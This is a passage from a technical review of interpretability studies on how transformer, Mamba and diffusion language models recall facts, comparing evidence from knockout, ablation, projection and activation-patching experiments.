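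When the relation comes first, the MLPs at the subject might already use it to find the answer. The final position would then depend little on the relation words, so blocking them should do less harm than usual. The extra harm from blocking the first position could easily hide this, so this version of the test can't show whether the models handle the two orders the same way.

### Counting related words in the subject's vector

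Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to find out what the subject's vector contains when it is most needed. They applied the model's output layer to an intermediate vector, as if it came from the last layer, and read off the highest-ranked words. Layer 40 of GPT-2 gave "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark" for Iron Man, and layer 22 of GPT-J gave "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" for Joe Montana.

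They turned this observation into a score, the attributes rate. For each subject, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a standard keyword search and kept those that contained the exact name in the text or a title. They then removed common words and very short tokens, which left a set $\mathcal{A}_s$ of about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,070 for GPT-J. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of the 50 highest-ranked tokens in the projection, the score is

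$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{A}_s|}{50}$$

At the last-subject position, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rates at the other positions tested. Using raw embeddings, the best token in each name averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, and the mean of a name's embeddings scored 4.1% and 11.5%. Most of the related words therefore appear only after the layers have processed the name.

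However, a word can be related to a subject without being a correct fact about it. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, layer 40 of GPT-2 ranked "Canucks", "Oilers", "Islanders" and "Leafs" highly. Messier played for the Canucks and the Oilers but not for the Islanders or the Leafs. All four could easily appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about him, since a player's biography also mentions opponents. A vector that encoded only "ice hockey, North America" might score well on this measure without distinguishing Messier from other players. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, similarly includes "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta".

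Vocabulary projection is also least reliable in the early layers, because training fits the output layer to vectors from the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) adds a learned translation for each layer before the projection. It reports that in two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the plain projection's top word was often the input word in more than half the layers. In a 12-layer model tested in *Darkness Visible* (2026), the plain projection predicted the next token correctly 3.0% of the time after the first layer, and the tuned version 9.0%. In the seventh layer, the rates were 10.8% and 19.0%, and by the last layer they were equal. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes that the plain projection's top words in early layers are hard to trust.

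Some of the rise in the attributes rate could thus come from the projection getting better rather than the vector getting richer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the projection works well. The late rise is the better argument, since a poor projection would also produce low scores early on.

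### Removing MLP and attention sublayers

Geva and colleagues next tested which sublayers put these words into the subject's vector. At the last-subject position, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention sublayers to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing the early MLPs cut the rate by about 88% on average, whereas removing attention cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. In Qwen models, however, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention contributed more than the MLPs at this position.

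Geva and colleagues also projected the value vectors that contributed most to the MLPs' output. One in layer 20 of GPT-2, strongly active for Beats Music, promoted "Technology", "Apple", "iPod", "cloud" and "software". This vector would help the model answer who owns Beats Music, though it looks more like a general entry for the technology industry than a record of one acquisition. They picked the examples by hand and did not measure how common such vectors are.

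The experiment measured related words in the subject's vector, not whether the model still answered correctly, so the 88% figure doesn't prove that early MLPs store the facts. The rate would also fall sharply if the early MLPs only combined "Beats" and "Music" into a recognizable name that later MLPs need.

Setting an output to zero removes information, but it may also produce a vector that never occurred in training. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information deletion and the damage caused by the unfamiliar vector spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with whichever constant harms the model least. They tested this on the smallest GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did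 only 11.1% as much damage as zero. Most of a typical component's apparent importance on this task was therefore a side effect of using zero.

That percentage doesn't apply to the attributes rate, a different measure in a larger model. The comparison between MLPs and attention is somewhat more reliable, because Geva and colleagues zeroed both in the same way. It would still be misleading if the later layers tolerated missing attention better than missing MLPs.

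Removal can also understate a component's role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is removed, another compensates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute such compensation to components that always oppose a signal. When the signal disappears, so does their opposition, and the output falls by less than the signal contributed. They studied judgments of true and false statements in four newer models, where 52 of the 81 downstream components that the signal could reach opposed it in this way. They also showed that zeroing a component removes more of the signal on some prompts than on others, which makes an average drop hard to interpret quantitatively.

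### Where the answer reaches the final position

If the subject's vector holds many related words, the model needs a way to select "Apple" from among them. Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention sublayer at the final position and checked whether its top word was the model's eventual answer. They call a match an extraction event. In GPT-2, at least one attention sublayer produced an extraction event for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. The events occurred mainly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject harmed predictions most.

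They then combined the measure with attention knockout. The table gives the percentage of prompts with an extraction event in at least one attention sublayer.

| What the final position could not attend to | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| The subject positions | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| All non-subject positions, including itself | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Everything except the last-subject position and itself | 44.4 | 34.8 |
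| Everything except the first position | 0 | 0 |

Attention relies on both the subject and the final position's own vector, which by then carries information about the relation. In GPT-2, these two positions alone were enough for attention to extract the answer in 44.4% of the prompts. Even with the subject blocked, attention produced the answer in over a quarter of the prompts in each model. In some of these cases, subject information may have leaked through relay tokens, and some prompts make the answer predictable without the subject.

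The MLPs' smaller share matters to the dispute because an MLP at the final position can receive both the subject and the relation as input. In some of the prompts where an MLP produced the answer, an attention sublayer had already produced it, and the MLP may only have strengthened it. In others, no attention sublayer produced it. An extraction event requires a single sublayer's output to rank the answer first, so several components that each raised "Apple" a little would not count as one.

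Another experiment linked extraction to the processing of the subject. Geva and colleagues fed the subject's vectors from an early layer to the attention sublayers in all later layers, bypassing the processing in between. Extraction fell by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other positions had a weaker effect. A single layer of processing at those positions raised the extraction rate from 0.05 to 0.59, so the vectors there are usable very early.

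This result shows that extraction depends on what the layers do to the subject, which the attributes rate alone could not show. It still does not show that the layers add facts. An early vector may not yet identify Beats Music, and an attention head would need that identification whether it stored the link from the company to Apple itself or read "Apple" from an enriched vector.

### The three-stage picture

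Geva and colleagues combine these results into one account, which runs as follows for "Beats Music is owned by":

1. At "Music", the early and middle MLPs add many words related to the company to the subject's vector.
2. Attention brings information about "owned" to "by", mostly in earlier layers than those where the subject's information crosses.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" use the relation to draw "Apple" from the subject's vector, and the model predicts it.

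This is often presented as the standard case for relation-agnostic enrichment. It supports the weak form, since the subject's vector comes to encode more related words and the model uses it. The strong form also requires that attention only select the fact, and two of Geva and colleagues' own findings cast doubt on this.

At extraction events, the right answer ranked first in the attention output by definition, but its average rank in the projection of the subject's vector was 999.5. That is still in the top 2% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the vector points roughly in the right direction. Hundreds of other words usually rank higher, though, so attention evidently does more than pass along the top word.

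The low rank has two possible explanations, which can't be distinguished by rank alone. The vector may encode the owner in a form that a suitable attention head can read but the output layer cannot. Ravfogel and colleagues' small models worked this way, with codes that a fixed map could translate for any subject. In that case, enrichment has happened and the projection misses it. Alternatively, the vector may identify Beats Music and its general field, and the head's weights supply the link to Apple.

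### Facts stored in attention heads

The head's weights offer more direct evidence. Geva and colleagues combined each head's linear map with the embedding matrix to get a table that scores every pair of tokens:

$$G^{\ell,h} = E^{\top} W_{VO}^{\ell,h} E$$

Each row of this table ranks the words that the head would promote if it attended to the raw embedding of a given token. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's table had the answer among the top ten words for a token in the subject's name. In GPT-2, these links between subject and answer were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24–45.

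This check starts from raw embeddings, so the links cannot come from anything the early MLPs wrote about the subject. In these cases the head itself contains the association, as in the mixed case described in the first section, and some retrieval happens at the extraction step.

The examples mix facts with guesses based on names. For iPod Classic, a head in layer 37 links "iPod" to "Apple", which is a genuine association. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, a head in layer 44 links "van" to "Amsterdam", which any Dutch name might trigger. Another head links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". The test allows ten words for each token of the name, so it would help to know how often it finds a link between a subject and an unrelated answer.

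The test found no link in the remaining 60–70% of events. In those cases, the heads may have been reading an enriched vector, or they may store links that start from the vector for a whole name, which no single token's embedding would reveal.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, later tested whether models depend on these stored links. They searched six models for heads whose weights map one kind of word to another, such as countries to their capitals, and then removed the strongest of these heads. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing the capital heads cut accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0, while accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 0.9. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, left accuracy on capitals at 0.95. In the same test for countries' languages, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.08. The drops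 in Llama-3.1 models were often smaller.

This is good evidence that attention weights contain information the models need for some relations. Zeroing the capital heads carries the risks described above, but general damage would also have shown up in the random and control comparisons. The search can only find links between single tokens, and countries and capitals are among the easiest facts to store that way. Elhelo and Geva found that the heads' mappings also predicted their output for most names that span several tokens. It is less clear that heads store links for thousands of companies or hockey players, since a model has seen far less text about each.

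### Recall and guesswork in the same prompts

A model can also answer correctly without recalling the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the same 1,209 GPT-2 prompts and found that the model might have used shortcuts on 510 of them. It could often predict the answer from the wording of the prompt or the sound of a person's name. For example, the next word is easy to predict in a prompt that says someone "professionally plays the sport of ice". About 365 prompts, some of them among the 510, concerned subjects with so few Wikipedia readers that GPT-2 had probably not memorized the fact.

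Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2. The exact recall set covered reasonably well-known subjects and included only prompts that the model answered correctly and consistently across several wordings, with no sign of a shortcut. The shortcut set used invented names, such as "Serok Nuvrome", that the model cannot have learned anything about. A third set contained prompts about obscure subjects that the model answered inconsistently, which they class as guesswork.

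In a repeat of the attention knockout on each set, blocking attention to the subject cut the answer's probability by 80% for exact recall, by 40% for guesswork and hardly at all for shortcuts. Attention also produced the answer more often for exact recall than in Geva and colleagues' mixed sample, while for shortcuts the answer seemed to come from MLPs at the final position. The original 60% drop thus appears to average over different processes and to understate how much exact recall depends on attention to the subject.

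The results gave less support to the second stage. Blocking attention to the relation words in early layers did less damage for exact recall than Geva and colleagues had found, and more for guesswork, at about 50%. The choice of facts is the simpler explanation for the smaller effect on exact recall, though it might instead mean that the relation plays a smaller part in recalling a fact than the three-stage account implies. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 covers only 191 facts, and for six of its seven relations the answer is a place. For the Japanese music style Shibuya-kei, "Japan" is a good answer to almost any question about places, so a model could complete "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" correctly with little use of the relation.

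## The same interventions in other kinds of model

The GPT-2 and GPT-J experiments point to the early MLPs at the last-subject position. Researchers have since run similar interventions on newer transformers, a model without attention, and models with bidirectional attention.

### Seventeen transformers from four families

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* covers 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers took 100 CounterFact sentences that the model completed correctly and intervened at the last-subject position in three ways.

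For the restoration test, they added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer predicted the answer, then restored the clean output of an attention or MLP sublayer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. For the severing test, they restored the subject's vector but kept the noisy outputs of either attention or the MLPs, to see how much of the recovery depended on that component. For the knockout test, they set the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP sublayers to zero and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked words were related to the subject, much as Geva and colleagues had done with ten sublayers.

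In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs stood out under both restoration and knockout. In Qwen models, early attention also had a large effect, and the researchers conclude that it contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. The DeepSeek models in the sample are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further. They mostly behaved like the models they came from, so they add little independent evidence.

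Results also varied within model families. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and blocking it did clear damage in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. None of the design features the researchers compared explains the split between families. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, for example, have the same type of attention and MLPs of almost the same width (14,336 and 13,824 neurons per layer), yet recall appeared to center on the MLPs in one and on attention in the other. Differences in training may be part of the cause.

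### Why restoration and severing disagreed

In Qwen, restoring early attention recovered much of the answer's probability, but severing it did almost no harm. To check first whether they had severed the wrong layers, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to find the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated. In Qwen's attention, this was the fourth layer. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when they severed the layers chosen this way.

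| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 0% | 84% |

They concluded that severing does not properly suppress attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They therefore relied on the knockout test, in which removing Qwen's early attention sharply reduced the number of related words.

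The set-up suggests more specifically that the two tests may disagree because Qwen's early attention mostly brings information from the first part of a name to the last part. Severing begins by restoring only the last-subject position, so for "Beats Music", the vector at "Music" is clean while "Beats" stays noisy. Later attention layers at "Music" still read the noisy "Beats", so their output is already close to its noisy value, and replacing it with that value changes little. Restoration instead inserts an attention output from a run in which both words were clean. If so, early attention combines the parts of the name and the MLPs still supply the facts, which fits the 84% loss from severing the MLPs.

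The researchers tested whether multi-token names were responsible for the stronger early-attention effect in Qwen and the DeepSeek model based on it. Both models still showed a stronger effect than the GPT models on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, so combining the parts of a name can't be the whole explanation.

The result doesn't show that attention stores facts, either. A one-token subject at the start of a prompt can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is a linear map of the subject's own vector. When that vector is noisy, restoring the attention output gives the later MLPs a clean signal identifying the subject, which may be all they need.

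When the subject was a single token, the token right after it also gained importance in all the models. This is the first position where a lookup could use both the subject and part of the relation. But the word there is often just "is" or "was", and its vector may only carry the subject's identity forward.

The knockout test shares the weaknesses of the original attributes rate and applies a looser standard. It accepts a word if a separate language model rates its similarity to any word on the subject's Wikipedia-based list at 0.7 or more. For example, "laptop" matches "computer", with a score of 0.71.

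Later work makes Qwen look less exceptional. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) ran a restoration test on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, restoring ten layers at a time. In both models, the MLPs at the last-subject position had the main early effect. Early attention also contributed in Qwen, but it was secondary. The two families therefore probably differ in degree.

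The dispute depends little on which sublayer does the early processing, because the causal mask makes the output of either one relation-agnostic when the subject comes first. But some CounterFact prompts put part of the relation before the subject, and an average over both kinds of prompt cannot show whether early attention moves information about the relation to the subject tokens in those prompts.

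### Mamba, which has neither attention nor MLPs

Mamba is a language model that replaces both attention and MLPs with a single repeated block. One path through the block carries information forward from earlier tokens, and another works on each token separately. The block multiplies the two results and passes the product through an output matrix. Mamba still processes tokens from left to right, so the argument from the causal mask applies to it too.

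Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, ran a restoration test on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with 400 facts. They swapped the subject for another, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan, instead of adding noise. As in transformers, restoring the original vector had a strong effect at the last-subject position in the early and middle layers, and at the final position in later layers. In Pythia, a transformer of the same size, the MLPs had an effect only at the subject. No part of Mamba's block specialized this way, and severing either of the block's paths or its output weakened the early effect. Evidently a model can process the subject early without separate MLP sublayers.

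Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that left-to-right reading itself produces this pattern, because the end of a name is the first point where a model can recognize the subject and use it. This would explain where the early processing happens, but not whether the model adds facts there or only identifies the subject.

Mamba also raises doubts about the order in the three-stage picture. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* blocked links into the final position on 672 prompts. Subject information reached that position in the later-middle layers of every model. GPT-2 depended on links from the relation words mainly in its earliest layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues had found that the relation words mattered in Mamba's early-to-middle layers, but they blocked the flow from those words to all later tokens. Relation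 information may first gather at the tokens in between and reach the final position afterward.

In the knockout experiments, blocking the final position's link to itself in the last nine layers of the original Mamba raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. The researchers do not explain this result. The change in probability after a knockout evidently does not always measure how much useful information the link carried.

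### Diffusion models, where the subject can receive the relation

Masked diffusion models are a harder test of the early-MLP finding because their attention runs in both directions, so "Music" can receive information from "owned" in the first layer. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", such a model fills in one or more mask tokens placed after the prompt.

Guo and colleagues studied two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In their version of the restoration test, the clean run hid only the answer, while the corrupted run also hid the subject. They restored parts of the clean run at the subject's positions. A score of 1 means the answer fully recovered, and 0 means the restoration had no effect.

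When they restored ten neighboring layers of LLaDA at a time, the effect had two peaks, at layers 0–8 and 18–25. Both came mainly from the MLPs. When they restored one sublayer at a time, only the attention in layer 0, the first layer, stood out, with a score of about 0.23. No single MLP scored above about 0.03. Combinations of early sublayers gave a different impression:

| Restored at the subject's positions | Score |
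|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

Eight separate MLP scores of 0.03 would add up to 0.24, but the eight MLPs together score 0.78. Testing one layer at a time therefore badly understates the early MLPs' combined effect.

Guo and colleagues call the late peak an artifact of adding up many small contributions. That argument alone is weak, since the early MLPs also have small individual effects, but their other experiments support the claim better. Restoring only the early MLPs scored 0.917, while restoring only the late ones scored 0.207. When they restored the early MLPs but held the late ones at their corrupted values, the score fell to 0.148. The late MLPs thus seem necessary for using what the early ones write, but restoring them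 alone recovers little of the answer.

To find out what the attention in layer 0 contributes, Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend to only one group of tokens at a time. Attending only to the relation words preserved 84% of the attention effect, and attending only to other subject tokens preserved 21%. They conclude that layer 0 brings the wording of the relation to the subject's position, and that the MLPs in layers 1–8 then use the subject and the relation together to look up the fact. This would be query-dependent retrieval, but it would happen much earlier than in a left-to-right model when the subject comes before the relation.

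Other studies agree only in part. Park and Jo also found an early MLP effect at the last subject position in LLaDA, a model trained from scratch without left-to-right attention, so left-to-right attention can't be the only cause. The peak effect was much smaller than in LLaMA, even for facts that the two models predicted with similar confidence. Park and Jo restored one position at a time, whereas Guo and colleagues restored the whole subject, so part of the information may be spread over the subject's other tokens.

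Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, instead place LLaDA's facts in the residual stream at layers 8–19 and find that attention or MLPs alone have only small effects. They averaged over just eight facts, and they restored one layer at a time, which would also have hidden the joint effect of the early MLPs.

Guo and colleagues found that Dream behaved similarly to LLaDA, with an early attention effect of about 0.25. They treat Dream as an independent replication, but its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, which already showed some early attention effect at the subject. Dream may have inherited part of the effect from Qwen2.5, in which the subject could not receive information from a relation that followed it.

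### Whether the early lookup uses the relation

The restoration scores do not directly test whether the MLPs use what attention brings them. Restoring an MLP means inserting its output from the clean run, whatever input it now receives. Restoring the attention in layer 0 as well cannot change those inserted outputs, so the rise from 0.781 to 0.943 must come through another path in the model.

The 84% figure is also hard to interpret. The relation words are visible in both the clean and the corrupted run, and their vectors are identical when they enter layer 0. The input that the subject's positions receive from these words can therefore differ only in the attention weight on each word. It is unclear why restoring those weights should recover a particular company's owner. Restoring them might instead make any answer that fits the relation more likely.

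Guo and colleagues ran a more direct experiment on Dream. They gave the model queries about films and used its vector at the film's name to search for evidence. Each film had four short texts, one each on its director, composer, screenwriter and producer. In queries about one film, the vector after the first layer (layer 0) matched the right text 54% of the time. When they subtracted the information that layer 0 had moved from the relation words, this fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Subtracting randomly chosen information of the same size made no difference. When they inserted the information for a different relation, the vector matched that relation's text 56% of the time, up from 15%.

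Removing the relation also lowered accuracy from 42% to 30% when the search used the key activations of the layer 1 MLP. This is good evidence that the relation reaches the subject's position and changes what the early MLPs respond to.

However, the experiment scored a match between vectors, not the model's answer. Each text also names its relation, so a vector that encodes "director" could match the right text without encoding who the director is. A test of the lookup itself would replace "director" with "composer" only in what layer 0 brings to the film's name, then check whether the model names the composer.

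## Copying hidden states from one prompt to another

The film experiment on Dream changed the question by inserting information from a different prompt. This is an example of activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts, saves a hidden vector from one run (the donor) and writes it over the vector at a chosen layer and position in the other run (the receiver). The remaining layers then run as usual. If the receiver's answer changes to fit the donor, the copied vector carried the information that caused the change.

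The inserted vector is one that the model produces itself, unlike a vector of zeros. The patch traces information about whichever part differs between the two prompts, the subject or the relation.

### Restoring one vector at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the version called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The restoration tests in the previous section are based on it. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the subject, restored one clean vector at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

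On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The restored vectors that recovered most of this loss fell into two groups: an early site in the middle layers at the last-subject position, and a late site in the last layers at the final position. A late site had to exist because restoring the last layer's vector at the final position restores the whole prediction.

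Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention sublayer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues compared the two types by restoring outputs from ten neighboring layers at a time.

| Restored | Position | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One full vector, layer 15 | Last subject | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject | 1.6 |
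| Ten attention outputs, around layer 32 | Final | about 8.0 |

Severing the MLPs at the last-subject position removed the effect of restoring vectors from the lowest layers, but vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. The rest of the model therefore depends on how the middle MLPs process a clean name. Severing attention instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

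Individual prompts sometimes differed from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word, and for the location of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX showed the same two sites, but early attention at the subject played a more visible role. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found an early MLP site in one multilingual model, EuroLLM, but not in another, XGLM. In both models, MLPs as well as attention mattered at the late site.

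### Two readings of the two sites

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a vector that encodes the subject and output memorized properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the final position. They tested this by editing the weights of one such MLP. Their proposal fits the enrichment account, in which the model writes "Seattle" into the vector for the Space Needle at the early site and attention retrieves it at the late site.

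If retrieval is query-dependent, copying the hidden state at the early site only restores a usable label for the Space Needle. Attention then brings this label to the late site, where either an MLP or the attention head itself supplies "Seattle".

Causal tracing cannot decide between these readings because it adds noise only to the subject. The relation stays intact, so the experiment doesn't test whether the restored vector would work for a different question. The late site in GPT-2 fits the enrichment account somewhat better, since attention matters more there than the MLPs do. But Fierro and colleagues found that in XGLM and EuroLLM, the late MLPs often produced the answer when no earlier attention sublayer had done so. In English, however, attention dominated, as in GPT-2. So in most of the languages tested, part of the retrieval may well happen in MLPs that receive both the subject and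 the relation as input.

A successful patch can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes swaps between prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Swapping an MLP's entire hidden activation hardly changed the answer, which agrees with the tiny single-layer effects in causal tracing, but swapping it along one specially chosen direction did. That effect vanished when the researchers kept only the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix can pass on. The successful patch therefore depended on a component that normally does not affect the MLP's output.

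### The relation controls the final position first

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used patching to measure when the relation and the subject reach the final position. The prompts came from eight families, three covering facts (capitals, official languages and chemical symbols) and five covering grammar and vocabulary, such as past tenses and opposites. "Entity" here means the word the relation applies to, such as "France" or "walk".

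Agarwal copied the final vector from a donor prompt into a receiver prompt, such as "The capital of France is". To trace the relation, Agarwal used the donor "The official language of France is" and counted "French" as a success. To trace the entity, Agarwal used "The capital of Japan is" and counted "Tokyo". Agarwal tested every second layer. The onset is the first tested layer at which the success rate exceeds 0.4 and stays above it at the next tested layer.

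| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Entity starts to win the conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24 |

The relation thus controls the final position 10–16 layers before the entity does. This gap shrinks to 4–10 layers at a threshold of 0.5, but the relation came first in every model at all four thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5.

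When donor and receiver concern the same country, the answer "French" could mean that the copied vector carried either the relation or the finished answer. The conflict test in the last column separates these possibilities by using a donor that differs from the receiver in both relation and country. The donor is "The official language of Japan is", while the receiver still asks for the capital of France. In the middle layers, the model usually answers "French", applying the donor's relation to the receiver's country. This happened in 79–86% of cases at the best layer for each model, while the donor's own answer, "Japanese", appeared in at most 11%. In the late layers, "Japanese" becomes the more common answer. By then the final vector largely determines the next word whatever the rest of the prompt contains, since even unrelated donors overwrote the answer in 92–97% of cases at their peak.

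Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found a similar sequence in Mistral-7B with subject-first prompts like "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". They replaced all the receiver's vectors at the final position, up to a chosen layer, with the donor's. When that layer was between 9 and 17, the model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject in 82–91% of cases, depending on the relation. When it was 18 or later, the model gave the donor's own answer in 87–98% of cases.

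Wang and colleagues also inserted the relation vector into a prompt with no relation, such as "Given France,". For most relations, accuracy was close to that for the full question, though company CEOs and the constellations of stars were harder. The model can therefore find the answer without the words of the relation in the prompt. It can use both subject and relation to look up the answer at the final position, after the relation has arrived there.

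An experiment on individual attention heads fits this division of labor. Chughtai and colleagues took the five heads that contributed most to words fitting the relation "plays the sport of" and swapped their outputs between prompts about different athletes. On average, the model did no worse. These heads promote sports in general, so the information about the particular athlete has to come from elsewhere.

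In the decoder-only multilingual models, Fierro and colleagues copied the last token's vector from an English prompt about France's capital into a Spanish prompt about France's official language. When the vector came from the middle layers, the model often gave the capital in Spanish, so the vector carried the relation but not yet the output language. Experiments using prompts with different subjects show that vectors from slightly later layers also carry the language, but not yet the answer. A subject vector built from text in one language thus works with a request built in another, which would be unlikely if the subject vector held its attributes only as words in the first language. Either a language-neutral code for each attribute or a language-neutral label for the subject would explain this.

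The order is less certain outside factual recall. Wang and colleagues found that information about the subject affected the final position from the first layer, before the relation did, for past tenses and comparatives. Five of Agarwal's eight families are tasks of this general type, yet Agarwal's averages show the opposite order. The two studies differ in models, wording and measures, and neither explains the disagreement.

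### Identity or answer

The dispute is about what information reaches the final position when the entity begins to determine the answer. Agarwal's success criterion does not settle this, because a donor vector that already contains "Tokyo" and one that contains only "Japan" and "capital of" both produce "Tokyo" if a later layer can combine the latter two.

Fierro and colleagues offer a partial answer by comparing the layers at which a copied vector begins to produce the donor's answer with the layers at which that answer appears in the vocabulary projection of a sublayer's output. In English, the two roughly coincided. If the label "Japan" had arrived long before an MLP turned it into "Tokyo", as in Merullo and colleagues' two-step variant, one might expect the copied vector to produce "Tokyo" well before the word appeared in any projection.

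This makes a long delay between arrival and lookup unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a lookup within a few layers. A label may also arrive early and later attention may override it, because the final position can still draw on the receiver's own subject after the patch. The donor's answer would then appear only once it was fully formed.

### Patching the subject's own position

Agarwal compared two places to insert the donor's vector, using 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different entities. In the early and middle layers, copying the vector at the entity's position changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while copying the one at the final position changed it in about 2.4%. In late layers, the figures were 2–4% for the entity's position and 88–97% for the final position. Agarwal concludes that the knowledge is available earlier but is routed to the final position only in late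 layers.

The routing half of that conclusion is well supported. But "knowledge" suggests that the early vector already contains the fact, and the experiment cannot show this. Replacing "France" with "Japan" at the embeddings, before any layer has run, turns the prompt into "The capital of Japan is", so the success rate is the model's ordinary accuracy on that question. It would be 100% for any country whose capital the model knows, even if the embedding were an arbitrary label.

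Patching at layer 10 is almost the same as replacing "France" with "Japan" in the prompt. The words before the country are identical in the two prompts, so the inserted vector is exactly what the model would have computed there if the word had been "Japan" from the start. The only difference is that information from "France" has had ten layers to reach "is". The success rate of 90–100% at early layers therefore shows that nothing decisive has reached "is" by then, and the sharp drop at later layers shows when it has.

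This timing evidence is useful and agrees with Geva and colleagues' attention knockout results. The MLPs at the country's position have many layers in which they could add facts before the transfer, but the patching score would be the same if they only preserved a label.

Another problem is that all eight prompt templates in Agarwal's appendix put the relation before the subject, as in "The capital of {X} is" and "The plural of {X} is". The donor's vector at "Japan" could already draw on "capital of", so even finding "Tokyo" in it would not show relation-agnostic enrichment.

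### Asking a different question of the same subject vector

Relation-first prompts allow a sharper test than subject-first prompts because the subject's vector can depend on the relation. In subject-first prompts, the causal mask makes the subject's vector identical for every relation, so swapping it between two relations changes nothing. If the MLPs at "France" in a relation-first prompt use "capital of" to retrieve Paris and discard the country's other attributes, the resulting vector should be of little use for answering a question about France's language.

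The conflict test contains this comparison, although Agarwal uses it to study timing. The model computed the vector at "France" after reading "The capital of", then received a final vector that encoded a question about language. It answered "French" in roughly four cases out of five, so the vector at "France" usually still held enough information to answer a different question.

Let $z_n$ be the vector at the final position and $z_{<n}$ the vectors at all earlier positions, both at the same layer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) explain that copying $z_n$ from prompt 1 into prompt 2 leaves the model in the same state as copying $z_{<n}$ from prompt 2 into prompt 1. So an experiment that successfully transfers the relation by copying $z_n$ also successfully transfers the subject, along with the other words, to a new question.

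They ran such patches on 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Most of their tasks asked the model to find an answer in a supplied text, but two tested its recall of facts about countries and well-known people, with questions such as "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?". In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the best patch made the model give the new question's answer at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. They report the same pattern for factual recall, though the facts covered only a few relations, such as continent, nationality and capital.

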